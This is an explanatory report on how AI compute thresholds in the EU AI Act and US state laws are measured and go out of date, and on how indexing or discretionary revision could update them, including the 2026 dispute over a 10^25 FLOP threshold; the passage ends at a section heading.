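# Automatic Indexing and Discretionary Revision of AI Compute Thresholds

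## What compute thresholds are and why a fixed number goes out of date

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal duty applies to an AI model or the company that trains it. Depending on the law, the company may have to notify a regulator, test the model for dangerous abilities, publish a safety plan or report serious incidents. The European Union and three US states have enacted fixed thresholds of this kind, at either 10^25 or 10^26 arithmetic operations. But AI developers have made their largest training runs several times bigger each year and have found ways to get more capability out of the same computation. A threshold that covered one or two models when it was chosen can cover dozens two years later, and by then it may miss some models that are as capable as the ones it covers.

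### Counting operations

Training exposes a model to large amounts of data and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. This takes arithmetic, and a floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of that arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps in the whole process. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. The European threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is a one followed by 25 zeros, and the American threshold, 10^26 FLOP, is ten times as large.

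FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast it is done. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's FLOP/s would then be the speedometer reading. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would therefore take about a thousand A100s running at full speed for a year, and more in practice, since chips rarely sustain their top speed. Some rules use both units. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, set a threshold of 10^26 total operations for models and, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recounts, a separate one of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters.

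A developer can work out a model's total from the hardware or from the model itself. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The other method needs only the size of the model and of its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of words into which developers cut text. The 6 reflects what training involves. For each token, the model's prediction costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters costs about four more. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

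6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That agrees with the estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps the main public database of AI training runs. Epoch estimates that the model's training compute was nearly four times the European threshold and well below the American one.

The formula must be applied carefully to "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of such models, counts only the active parameters when it applies the formula for EU purposes. Its larger model comes to about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a twentieth of the EU threshold, and would stay far below the threshold even if every chip had run at full speed throughout training. A rough estimate is enough for a model that far below the threshold, but for one close to it, the accounting rules can determine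 whether it crosses.

One of those rules concerns which operations count. After the main run, called pre-training, developers usually refine a model by fine-tuning it on narrower data and by reinforcement learning, in which the training process rewards good outputs. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes these later stages, along with the generation of synthetic training data. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original run. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds around 1% to the total (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of in 2024), that downstream companies repeat it many times, and that the statistical link between compute and performance is based on pre-training data. But they also report that post-training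 improvements can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Leaving those stages out keeps the measurement simple but ignores a large source of capability. A clause that later moves the threshold has to use the same definition as the original law, or it will compare unlike totals.

### Why lawmakers use compute

The case for compute starts from scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall fairly regularly as developers increase training compute, along with data and parameters. Lower error tends to bring greater ability, and some abilities are dangerous if misused. Regulators could test for those abilities directly only once there is a model to test, but a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when there is still time to notify an authority and prepare safeguards. Outsiders such as cloud companies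 can also check the figure without seeing the model's design. And because compute costs money, a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model at tens of millions of dollars in 2025.

Total training compute is only loosely linked to danger, however, because it predicts a model's average error well but not its particular skills. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until training passed about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. For this reason, Heim and Koessler want thresholds to serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer study, with the results of that study deciding which safeguards a company must adopt. A filter can tolerate some error in both directions,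 but error builds up if nobody adjusts the threshold.

### The thresholds in law

| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | What crossing it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Applies since 2 August 2025 | Presumption of "systemic risk": notification, model evaluation, incident reporting, cybersecurity |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Issued October 2023, revoked January 2025 | Reports to the federal government |
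| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Transparency, safety and reporting duties |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Transparency, safety and reporting duties |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 | Signed 6 July 2026, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits for large developers |

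The thresholds have different legal effects. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model above 10^25 is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". In Illinois, 10^26 is part of the definition of a "frontier model". Illinois also applies a revenue test, imposing heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. This test reduces the effect of an outdated compute threshold, since a small company that passes 10^26 takes on only the lighter duties.

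### More models above the line

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25. The first above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 in February 2025. That is a 22-fold increase in 23 months, or about fivefold a year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of the growth rate for the most compute-intensive language models since 2020. At that rate, a threshold equal to the compute of today's largest training run would be a tenth of the largest run after about 17 months, and less than a hundredth after three years.

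Once the leading developers pass a fixed threshold, others follow. During 2024 they announced roughly two models a month above 10^25. Epoch's list had reached 33 by June 2025, and its researchers could not rule out another 22, though they thought these were probably below the threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months, and that the European Commission had not committed to an update despite calls from experts and EU governments. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above the threshold by the end of 2028.

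For 10^26 the main projection comes from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published in May 2025. It combined trends in spending, chip performance and the length of training runs with the historical spread of models below the largest one. The median scenario had ten models above 10^26 by 2026, and then:

| Models above 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
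| Conservative scenario | about 10 | 61 |
| Median scenario | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive scenario | about 80 | 528 |

The conservative row shows the count if spending on the largest computing clusters levels off and only one or two companies sustain even that level. The count still reaches 61 because other developers keep reaching the threshold years after the leaders passed it.

Published estimates have so far fallen short of Epoch's median projection. Only two models on Epoch's June 2025 list had estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26). xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, is a third, and Epoch still listed it as the largest known training run in September 2026. Three is a minimum, and the true number could be much higher, because developers had released too little information for Epoch to give numerical estimates for eight of the 33 models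 on the June 2025 list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The largest known run has also barely grown since Grok-3, although fivefold annual growth would have made it more than ten times larger by September 2026. Secrecy may explain this, or a real slowdown in the growth of single runs. The published figures don't settle which, and they give Epoch's projection little support without refuting it.

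The counts above 10^25 are more reliable but still uncertain. Epoch rated only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision. For many of the others, it inferred compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tests it on models whose compute is known. Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, actually used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method estimates 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly place it above the European threshold. Epoch also counts all versions built on one training run as a single model, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 count once. A regulator who counted each substantially modified release separately would get a longer list.

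Covering many models becomes a problem when those just above the threshold are ordinary, because regulators and companies then spend their limited effort on paperwork for them. If every model above 10^25 FLOP is dangerous, a law that covers 300 of them is working as intended. Epoch concluded that any law with a compute threshold would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

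### Capable models below the line

The opposite error is harder to see because no list records the models that a threshold misses. Researchers keep improving training methods, data and model designs, so reaching a given level of ability takes less compute over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that these improvements are equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. If that rate held, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would take about 10^25 two and a half years later, and a law with a 10^26 threshold would miss new models as capable as those it first covered.

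Epoch has to allow for the same effect in its own work. It declined to estimate the compute of Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro from test scores because the model came out later than those in the comparison. Newer methods reach the same score with less compute, so the estimate would have been too high.

Developers can also move effort out of training. A "reasoning" model does extra computation each time it answers a question, and none of that counts toward its training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither the EU AI Act nor Executive Order 14110 addressed this extra computation. Epoch judged OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, likely to be below 10^25. GPT-4 is above 10^25, though o4-mini is much better at mathematics. *Beyond Training* also lists ways to reduce training computation that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller existing model,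 reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a model instead of starting afresh. Laws that count the computation behind an inherited model close some of these routes, but they don't address better methods that anyone can use from the start.

So the two errors call for opposite corrections. Raising the threshold shortens the list of covered models but excludes more of the capable low-compute models. Lowering it covers some of those models but also adds many harmless ones.

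### Three responses, and the question of direction

Legislators can leave the threshold unchanged. Companies can then plan around the same figure for years, but the law's coverage can change without a vote as the technology develops.

Indexing a compute threshold means changing it by a formula fixed in advance, without a new decision about its level. A law might reset the threshold every January to one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run on record. Companies can predict the new threshold if they can see the data used in the formula, but the thin public record of training runs above 10^26 operations shows that they often cannot.

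Another option is discretionary revision, in which an official or the legislature changes the threshold by judgment after looking at the evidence. The EU AI Act takes this approach. It lets the Commission amend the number and contains no automatic formula. Officials and legislators can consider evidence that a formula leaves out, such as test results or incidents, but the threshold changes only if they act. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to a change.

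Whether a threshold is revised by formula or by judgment, someone has to decide which way it should move. A formula tied to the size of the largest training runs would raise the 10^25 threshold as long as those runs keep growing, while one tied to better training methods would lower it. Heim and Koessler consider falling compute requirements a good reason to lower the threshold. They also see good reasons to raise it, such as evidence that the covered models pose little risk and the arrival of smaller companies for whom compliance is a heavy burden. They add that the right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can withstand misuse, neither of which has to change in step with compute.

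## Deciding what the threshold should hold constant

Before choosing a formula or an official to update the threshold, a drafter has to decide what the update should preserve. When a legislature adopts a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, that figure covers a certain number of companies, is a certain distance from the largest training run, corresponds roughly to some level of ability, and costs a certain amount of money to reach. As training runs grow, methods improve and chips get cheaper, keeping each of these fixed would require a different threshold, so a single number can preserve only one of them. Which one the drafter chooses largely determines whether the threshold rises or falls.

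### Four possible targets

The simplest thing to hold constant is the number of companies the law covers. A regulator with enough staff to supervise ten developers might want to cover about ten, in which case the threshold would have to sit just below the largest training run of the tenth-biggest developer and rise as that developer's runs grew. Heim and Koessler see some merit in covering a small group. They want compute to serve mainly as a first filter, but they would let it decide safeguards directly where the threshold is so high that only a few well-funded companies reach it. However, the number of companies covered has no connection to how dangerous their models are. If two of the ten developers left the business, the threshold would have to fall until it covered two smaller ones, whose models would be no more dangerous than before.

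A law can also pick out companies without using training compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate developers instead of models, with duties that might begin once a company's yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passes a set amount. A spending threshold may work better for a drafter who mainly cares which companies the law covers, and the drafter can then use the compute threshold for something else.

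Keeping the threshold a constant distance from the frontier requires defining "frontier", which can mean the most compute or the most capability. If it means the most compute, the threshold might stay at a tenth of the largest training run so far. The rationale is that nobody has had time to study the largest models' abilities. As the frontier advances, the law stops covering older models, which makes sense only if regulators and companies have by then learned enough about them to stop worrying.

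A drafter more concerned with what models can do would fix a level of capability. California's legislature tried this in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, one version of the bill also covered models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP if they were likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more. Because the comparison was fixed at 2024, a developer could not avoid the law by using better methods to build an equally capable model with less compute.

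Someone still has to decide which capability counts. Heim and Koessler would look at the finished product, such as ChatGPT, rather than the raw model produced by pretraining. They suggest that regulators could also leave a margin of about a factor of ten for improvements that developers have not yet found. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a different measure, pretraining loss, which is the raw model's error in predicting text. Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. But loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds afterwards, including much of a model's skill at science problems and programming. Kaplan thinks that any complete scheme for limiting AI progress would have to make up for the drawbacks of loss.

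Danger can also change while capability stays constant. Some industries set limits on danger directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of British nuclear power, where a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. They would like AI regulators to work towards similar limits, but consider current estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions.

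Heim and Koessler treat efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a threshold meant to hold danger constant may need to fall. The threshold could stay the same or even rise if AI helps defenders more than attackers, or if society gets better at withstanding misuse. A formula can follow a steady trend in training methods, but neither of these factors has a comparable trend for it to follow.

The last option is to hold the cost of the training run constant. A company that can spend $100 million on one run can presumably afford people to test the result, while a university laboratory may not be able to. As chips improve, the same money buys more operations, so a threshold tied to a fixed sum has to rise. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper chips do not make a model trained with 10^26 FLOP any safer, so a regulator who raises the threshold because chips have become cheaper is accepting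 more risk in order to spare smaller companies.

Heim and Koessler make a similar argument about better training methods. They say these methods can bring startups and academics within the scope of a given threshold, which is a reason to raise it. This argument is weaker, because a better method makes 10^26 operations more productive but no cheaper, and would draw in more developers only by making runs of that size more worth paying for. If they are right, though, the direction in which to move the threshold depends on the regulator's aim. Better methods are a reason to lower it if the aim is to track capability, but a reason to raise it if the aim is to limit the burden on small developers.

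### Above, at or below the frontier

Heim and Koessler also sort possible thresholds by where they lie relative to the most compute-intensive models of the day. In 2024 they put that frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

Executive Order 14110 set its threshold above the frontier, which then meant 10^26 operations or more. A threshold this high covers models that nobody has yet trained. Their abilities are the hardest to predict, and early notice of them gives a government some idea of what is coming. The threshold burdens few companies, but the law may miss dangerous models already in use.

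A threshold at the frontier also covers models that may already show warning signs. Some companies have reported that their models have no dangerous abilities, but a government may want to check this and make sure that every developer at that level runs the tests. Heim and Koessler place the EU AI Act's threshold at this level. A threshold below the frontier, at 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP in 2024, leaves a wide margin of safety but is the most likely to burden developers of harmless models. They considered such a threshold very cautious at the time but thought it might be justified later if society adapts too slowly to what models can do.

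A fixed threshold falls into lower tiers as training runs grow. The largest known run is now about 5 × 10^26, so by the same tenfold bands, a threshold of 10^26 covers models at the frontier, and one of 10^25 also covers models well below it. California, New York and Illinois enacted the executive order's number, but a law that uses it now covers models that already exist.

Whether that drift is a fault depends on what the legislature intended. For the EU, Heim and Koessler infer the intent from the wording of the AI Act. The Act attaches systemic risk to models with "high impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition gives no date. They argue that if the legislators had meant the most advanced models of 2024, they would have said so for legal certainty. The definition therefore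 arguably covers whichever models are at or above the frontier at any given time, and the Commission would need to adjust the 10^25 figure as the frontier moves.

A change in the UK government's definition of frontier AI supports the same view. The definition referred to "today's most advanced models" in 2023 but only to "the most advanced models" in 2024. Koessler and colleagues take this to imply that the frontier changes as models improve.

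This is a persuasive reading of the words, but it fits less well with a category called systemic risk, since a model does not become less dangerous when someone releases a better one. Article 51(3), which covers when the Commission should amend the threshold, doesn't settle the matter. It mentions algorithmic improvements, which would lower a threshold that tracks a fixed level of capability. It also mentions increased hardware efficiency, which would be a reason to raise the threshold. Heim and Koessler suspect that this mention reflects a misunderstanding, because cheaper computation changes who can afford a model but not the model's risk. The amendments must also make the thresholds "reflect the state of the art", which suggests following the frontier. A Commission official could cite Article 51(3) to support either raising or lowering the threshold.

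### Why the targets pull in opposite directions

Some arithmetic shows how quickly the targets separate. Take a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and three illustrative rates: the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability 3-fold a year, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year. After *t* years the thresholds are:

constant distance from the largest run: 10^26 × 4.5^t

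constant capability: 10^26 ÷ 3^t

constant cost: 10^26 × 1.4^t

| What stays constant | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the largest run | 4.5 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 9.1 × 10^27 |
| Cost of the run | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Capability | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

After two years, the threshold that follows the largest run is about 180 times the one that follows capability. A threshold that holds the number of companies constant has no fixed growth rate. It rises at the rate in the top row if the tenth-biggest developer's runs grow as fast as the leader's, more slowly if smaller developers fall behind, and faster if they catch up.

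Other published rates change how far each threshold moves but not its direction, because a threshold tied to the largest run rises whenever those runs grow and one tied to capability falls whenever methods improve. At Epoch AI's rate of fivefold growth a year, the threshold tied to the largest run reaches 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. At the fourfold rate that Heim and Koessler reported in 2024, it reaches 1.6 × 10^27. If methods improve enough to double the value of compute every nine months, the threshold tied to capability falls to 1.6 × 10^25 after two years. If the apparent halt in the growth of the largest known runs since early 2025 is real, the top row of the table would stay near 10^26 while the bottom row kept falling.

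The word "capability" can also lead to either result, depending on whether the law ties it to a specific date. Suppose a law covers any model as capable as the best of its day. The best models improve because training runs get larger and methods get better. Over two years, their effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year, grows by 4.5² × 3², or about 182-fold. But a developer trying to match them can use the better methods too, which cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3², or 9. The threshold therefore rises by a factor of 182/9, or about 20, from 10^26 to 2 × 10^27, as it would if the law had followed the largest run.

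The threshold would have fallen to 1.1 × 10^25 over the same two years if the comparison had been fixed at one date, as in SB 1047. Heim and Koessler read the EU Act as implying that the threshold should rise. A drafter can reverse the direction in which the threshold moves by adding a year to the clause or deleting one.

The calculation for the moving standard assumes that the largest training runs produce the most capable models. In December 2026, a leading developer gave a reason to doubt this assumption.

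### The 2026 dispute over 10^25

The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026) proposes duties for developers that build models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The framework adjusts the revenue figure for inflation but contains no formula for adjusting the compute figure. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic adds that the compute needed to train dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

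By October, a draft federal bill from Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, described the draft as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 17 October in a post headed "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the opening, in which he concedes that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicts that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that on 30 November he put leading models at roughly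 10²⁷ FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold, and argued that richer companies could absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

Four days later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of capability, and some had used considerably less compute than that. According to a summary of his statement in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, and that reliance on it had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He acknowledged that publishing the information would put Anthropic at some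 competitive disadvantage.

Sacks's and McCandlish's claims about the size of frontier models are compatible. Sacks was describing the models with the most compute, while McCandlish was describing models near the top in capability. Sacks's figure of 10^27 is about twice the largest run on Epoch AI's list, which is incomplete because of secrecy. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes McCandlish's clarification that his figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26. So 10^25 may be a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs, but more than a tenth of that used for some of the most capable models.

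The disclosure also shows how poorly outsiders know these totals. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Claude Opus 4 series and now thinks several of those models fall below 10^26. However, McCandlish's statement gives only an upper bound and no figures for individual models. He also claims that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors and that a lower threshold might therefore affect it more than most, but this is the company's belief, since it cannot see its competitors' data.

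The two sides disagree about which companies the law would cover. A startup that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP but earns $50 million and spends $200 million on research would have no obligations under the June framework. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* counts four companies that meet both conditions, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, with Meta as a possible fifth. If the bill keeps both conditions, Sacks's objection does not currently hold for small startups. His word "eventually" is easier to defend, because the revenue condition rises only with inflation and more companies will pass $500 million as the AI business grows. Few people would call a company of that size a startup, though.

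Better information could settle those questions, but not what the threshold is for. Sacks asks whether 10^25 is still the frontier, which is the right test if the law should cover a few leading companies and leave everyone else alone. Anthropic's framework starts from models with "strong enough capabilities to pose catastrophic risks". On that view, the largest model's lead hardly matters, because a model 100 times smaller could still be dangerous. McCandlish's disclosure is good evidence that 10^26 misses capable models, but it gives Sacks no reason to accept the burden of covering them.

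Some of Sacks's objections would apply at any threshold. *Fortune*'s *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that in August Sacks complained of long queues for testing and approval and of a handicap against China, and wrote that AI is "too powerful to centralize". The article replies that San Francisco supports more than 3,000 restaurants despite regulating them closely. That example shows that rules and competition can coexist, but it is weak evidence of what AI testing would cost a small developer.

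At the illustrative rates above, a threshold tied to the largest run and one tied to capability diverge by a factor of 13.5 a year. Even if both started at 10^26, they would be 100-fold apart after about 21 months.

Efficiency gains at those rates do not fully explain Anthropic's change of position, though. The company backed 10^26 when it supported California's law, which passed in September 2025, and McCandlish says it regarded the figure as a starting point. If efficiency triples each year, nine months of gains would lower the equivalent threshold from 10^26 to about 4.4 × 10^25. Efficiency alone would justify 10^25 by June 2026 only if methods had improved at a rate of more than 20-fold a year. Either methods improved much faster than the usual estimates, or Anthropic now wants to cover less capable models than the California threshold was designed to reach.

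Anthropic's two conditions can serve both purposes, because the compute threshold can be lowered as a given capability takes less compute to reach, while the revenue and spending thresholds limit the number of companies covered. However, a small company with very efficient methods could train a dangerous model and have no obligations under the law if its revenue was below $500 million and its research spending was below $1 billion.

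## Indexing to the largest training runs

A threshold that stays a constant distance behind the largest training runs needs only a short formula:

threshold = k × reference run

The reference run is the compute of a recent large training run, or a figure calculated from several of them, and k is a fraction such as one-tenth. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* calls the result a "frontier-connected" threshold, where the frontier means the most compute. The threshold rises as the largest runs grow, whereas one tied to better training methods would fall. In the paper's example, a regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months. Any model trained in the next three months with at least one-tenth of that model's compute is subject to extra reporting duties. Each new threshold applies immediately. A drafter could change the value of k (0.1 here), how often the regulator measures,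 or when a new threshold takes effect.

### Choosing the reference run

The simplest reference is the single largest run, but it lets one developer move the threshold for everyone. Suppose the largest runs of ten developers are spread evenly from 4.1 to 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, k is 0.1, and an eleventh developer then completes a run of 10^27 FLOP.

| Reference run | Threshold before | Threshold after | Change |
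|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 | +100% |
| Fifth largest | 4.6 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^25 | +2% |
| Average of the ten largest | 4.6 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 | +13% |

The fifth-largest run hardly changes because a new run, however large, only moves the others down one place. An ordinary average gives less protection against a single very large run, and would also double if the new run took 5 × 10^27 FLOP. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten totals multiplied together, would rise by only 28%.

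The release of xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025 was a more extreme case than this example. The highest numerical estimate on Epoch AI's list had been 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. A threshold of one-tenth of the largest run would have risen ninefold, from 5.0 × 10^24 to 4.6 × 10^25. Only six of the 25 models with numerical estimates on the mid-2025 list are above the higher figure, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are all below it. The fifth-largest estimate was 3.6 × 10^25 both before and after Grok-3.

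Epoch AI uses an nth-largest rule in its research, defining a frontier model as one that was among the top five by training compute when it was released. A drafter who borrows that definition also has to change k, because the fifth-largest run can be far smaller than the largest. By public estimates, the leading developer's largest run (xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26) is ten times the size of the fifth-ranked developer's (Gemini 1.0 Ultra). A threshold equal to the fifth-ranked developer's run therefore starts at the same level as one set at a tenth of the largest run.

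The law should also count only one run per developer. The two largest runs with published estimates, Grok-3 and Grok 4, both belong to xAI, so a rule based on the second-largest run would otherwise still depend on one company.

### The fraction and the dates

Cutting k tenfold would only roughly triple the number of new models the regulator has to cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts how many new models a year will fall within various distances of the largest training run from 2025 to 2028. Its median forecasts are 6 to 8 models a year with k at about 0.32, 14 to 16 at 0.1, and 20 to 24 at about 0.03. If k is high, though, the covered band is hardly wider than the error in compute estimates. At 0.32 the band spans a factor of 3.2, while Epoch's method of inferring compute from test scores is off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

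Dates matter more, because the largest run may keep growing between the day the regulator measures it and the day the threshold stops applying. Suppose the largest run grows at the illustrative rate of 4.5-fold a year, and the regulator measures it on 30 June, multiplies by 0.1 and applies the result throughout the next calendar year. The threshold would be about one twenty-first of the largest run on 1 January and about one ninety-fifth by 31 December. For the threshold to be one-tenth of the largest run in the middle of that year, the drafter would need to set the multiplier k at 0.45. With quarterly measurement and no delay, a multiplier of 0.1 would keep the threshold between a tenth and a fifteenth of the largest run.

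Delays are usually meant to give companies notice. Companies need less notice when the threshold is rising, because a developer who plans for the current threshold can only end up with lighter duties. But a falling threshold can start to cover a model that is already being trained. The law can avoid this by applying the threshold that was in force when training began. This rule is also slightly stricter when the threshold is rising.

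### Kumar and Manning's forecast

The main evidence for indexing to the largest run is the forecast Kumar and Manning published in April 2025. They started from Epoch's database of notable models, which includes a model if it is highly cited, expensive, widely used, historically significant or the best of its time at something. About 450 entries had compute estimates. They fitted their method to the 296 from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because new models take some months to appear in the database.

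They first estimated how much compute the world will devote to AI. Historical data suggested that training compute grows 6.3-fold a year, while a separate forecast by Romeo Dean, based on chip production and spending, gave 3.4-fold for all AI work. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight, which yields about 4.1-fold a year, and they acknowledge that this weighting is subjective. They then assigned 40% of the total to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments, running models for customers, and other uses.

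The next step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. In each year from 2017 to 2023, the data fitted a simple relationship:

share of compute spent on models of relative size m or smaller = m^a

Here m is a model's compute as a fraction of that year's largest run, and the exponent a was always close to 1. If a is exactly 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest use 90% of the compute, those in the next tenfold band use 9%, and so on. To set the size of the largest run, Kumar and Manning assumed it uses between 5% and 50% of the year's training compute. GPT-3 used 46% in 2020, and Google's Minerva used 15% in 2022. The simulation then draws models at random in each size band until the band's compute runs out. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives the median, with the 90% range in brackets.

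| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The contrast between 165 and 15 overstates the advantage of indexing, because the fixed-threshold rows are cumulative while the bottom row counts one year's releases. Subtracting each year's median from the next year's gives about 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028. So in 2028 a fixed threshold would capture roughly three times as many new models as an indexed one.

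The steadiness of the bottom row also owes a lot to how the simulation works. Write C for the year's training compute and s for the share that the largest run takes. Models within a factor of ten of the largest use about 0.9 × C between them, and a typical one uses about s × C ÷ 3.2. Dividing the first amount by the second gives the number of models:

number of models ≈ 2.8 ÷ s

C cancels out, so growth in total compute has no effect on the count. The count is about 57 models if the largest run takes 5% of the compute and about 6 if it takes half. Since Kumar and Manning drew s from the same range for every year from 2025 to 2028, the median was bound to stay roughly level. Their forecast shows that an indexed threshold gives a steady count if the industry stays about as concentrated as they assume, but it is not evidence that the industry will stay that way.

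The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest varied more in the past, with 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. When Kumar and Manning ran their method on those years, each count fell inside its 90% range, but the ranges were wide (5 to 24 for 2020, for example). For 2024 they fixed the largest run at GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which was small for the amount of compute then in use, and the median count was 31, twice the figure for later years.

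Epoch AI had to make a similar assumption for its projections, after finding only a weak historical trend. Its median scenario assumes 11 notable models in 2030 with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, while its conservative scenario assumes 3 and its aggressive scenario 56.

The fixed-threshold forecasts are sensitive to assumptions too. Under the alternatives Kumar and Manning tested, the median number of models above 10^25 by the end of 2028 ranges from 137 to 359. The highest figure comes from assigning smaller models a larger share of the compute, to account for small models missing from the database. None of these figures is a count of models under the EU AI Act, which does not cover models available only in other countries but may apply to companies that substantially modify someone else's model.

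### The forecast against events

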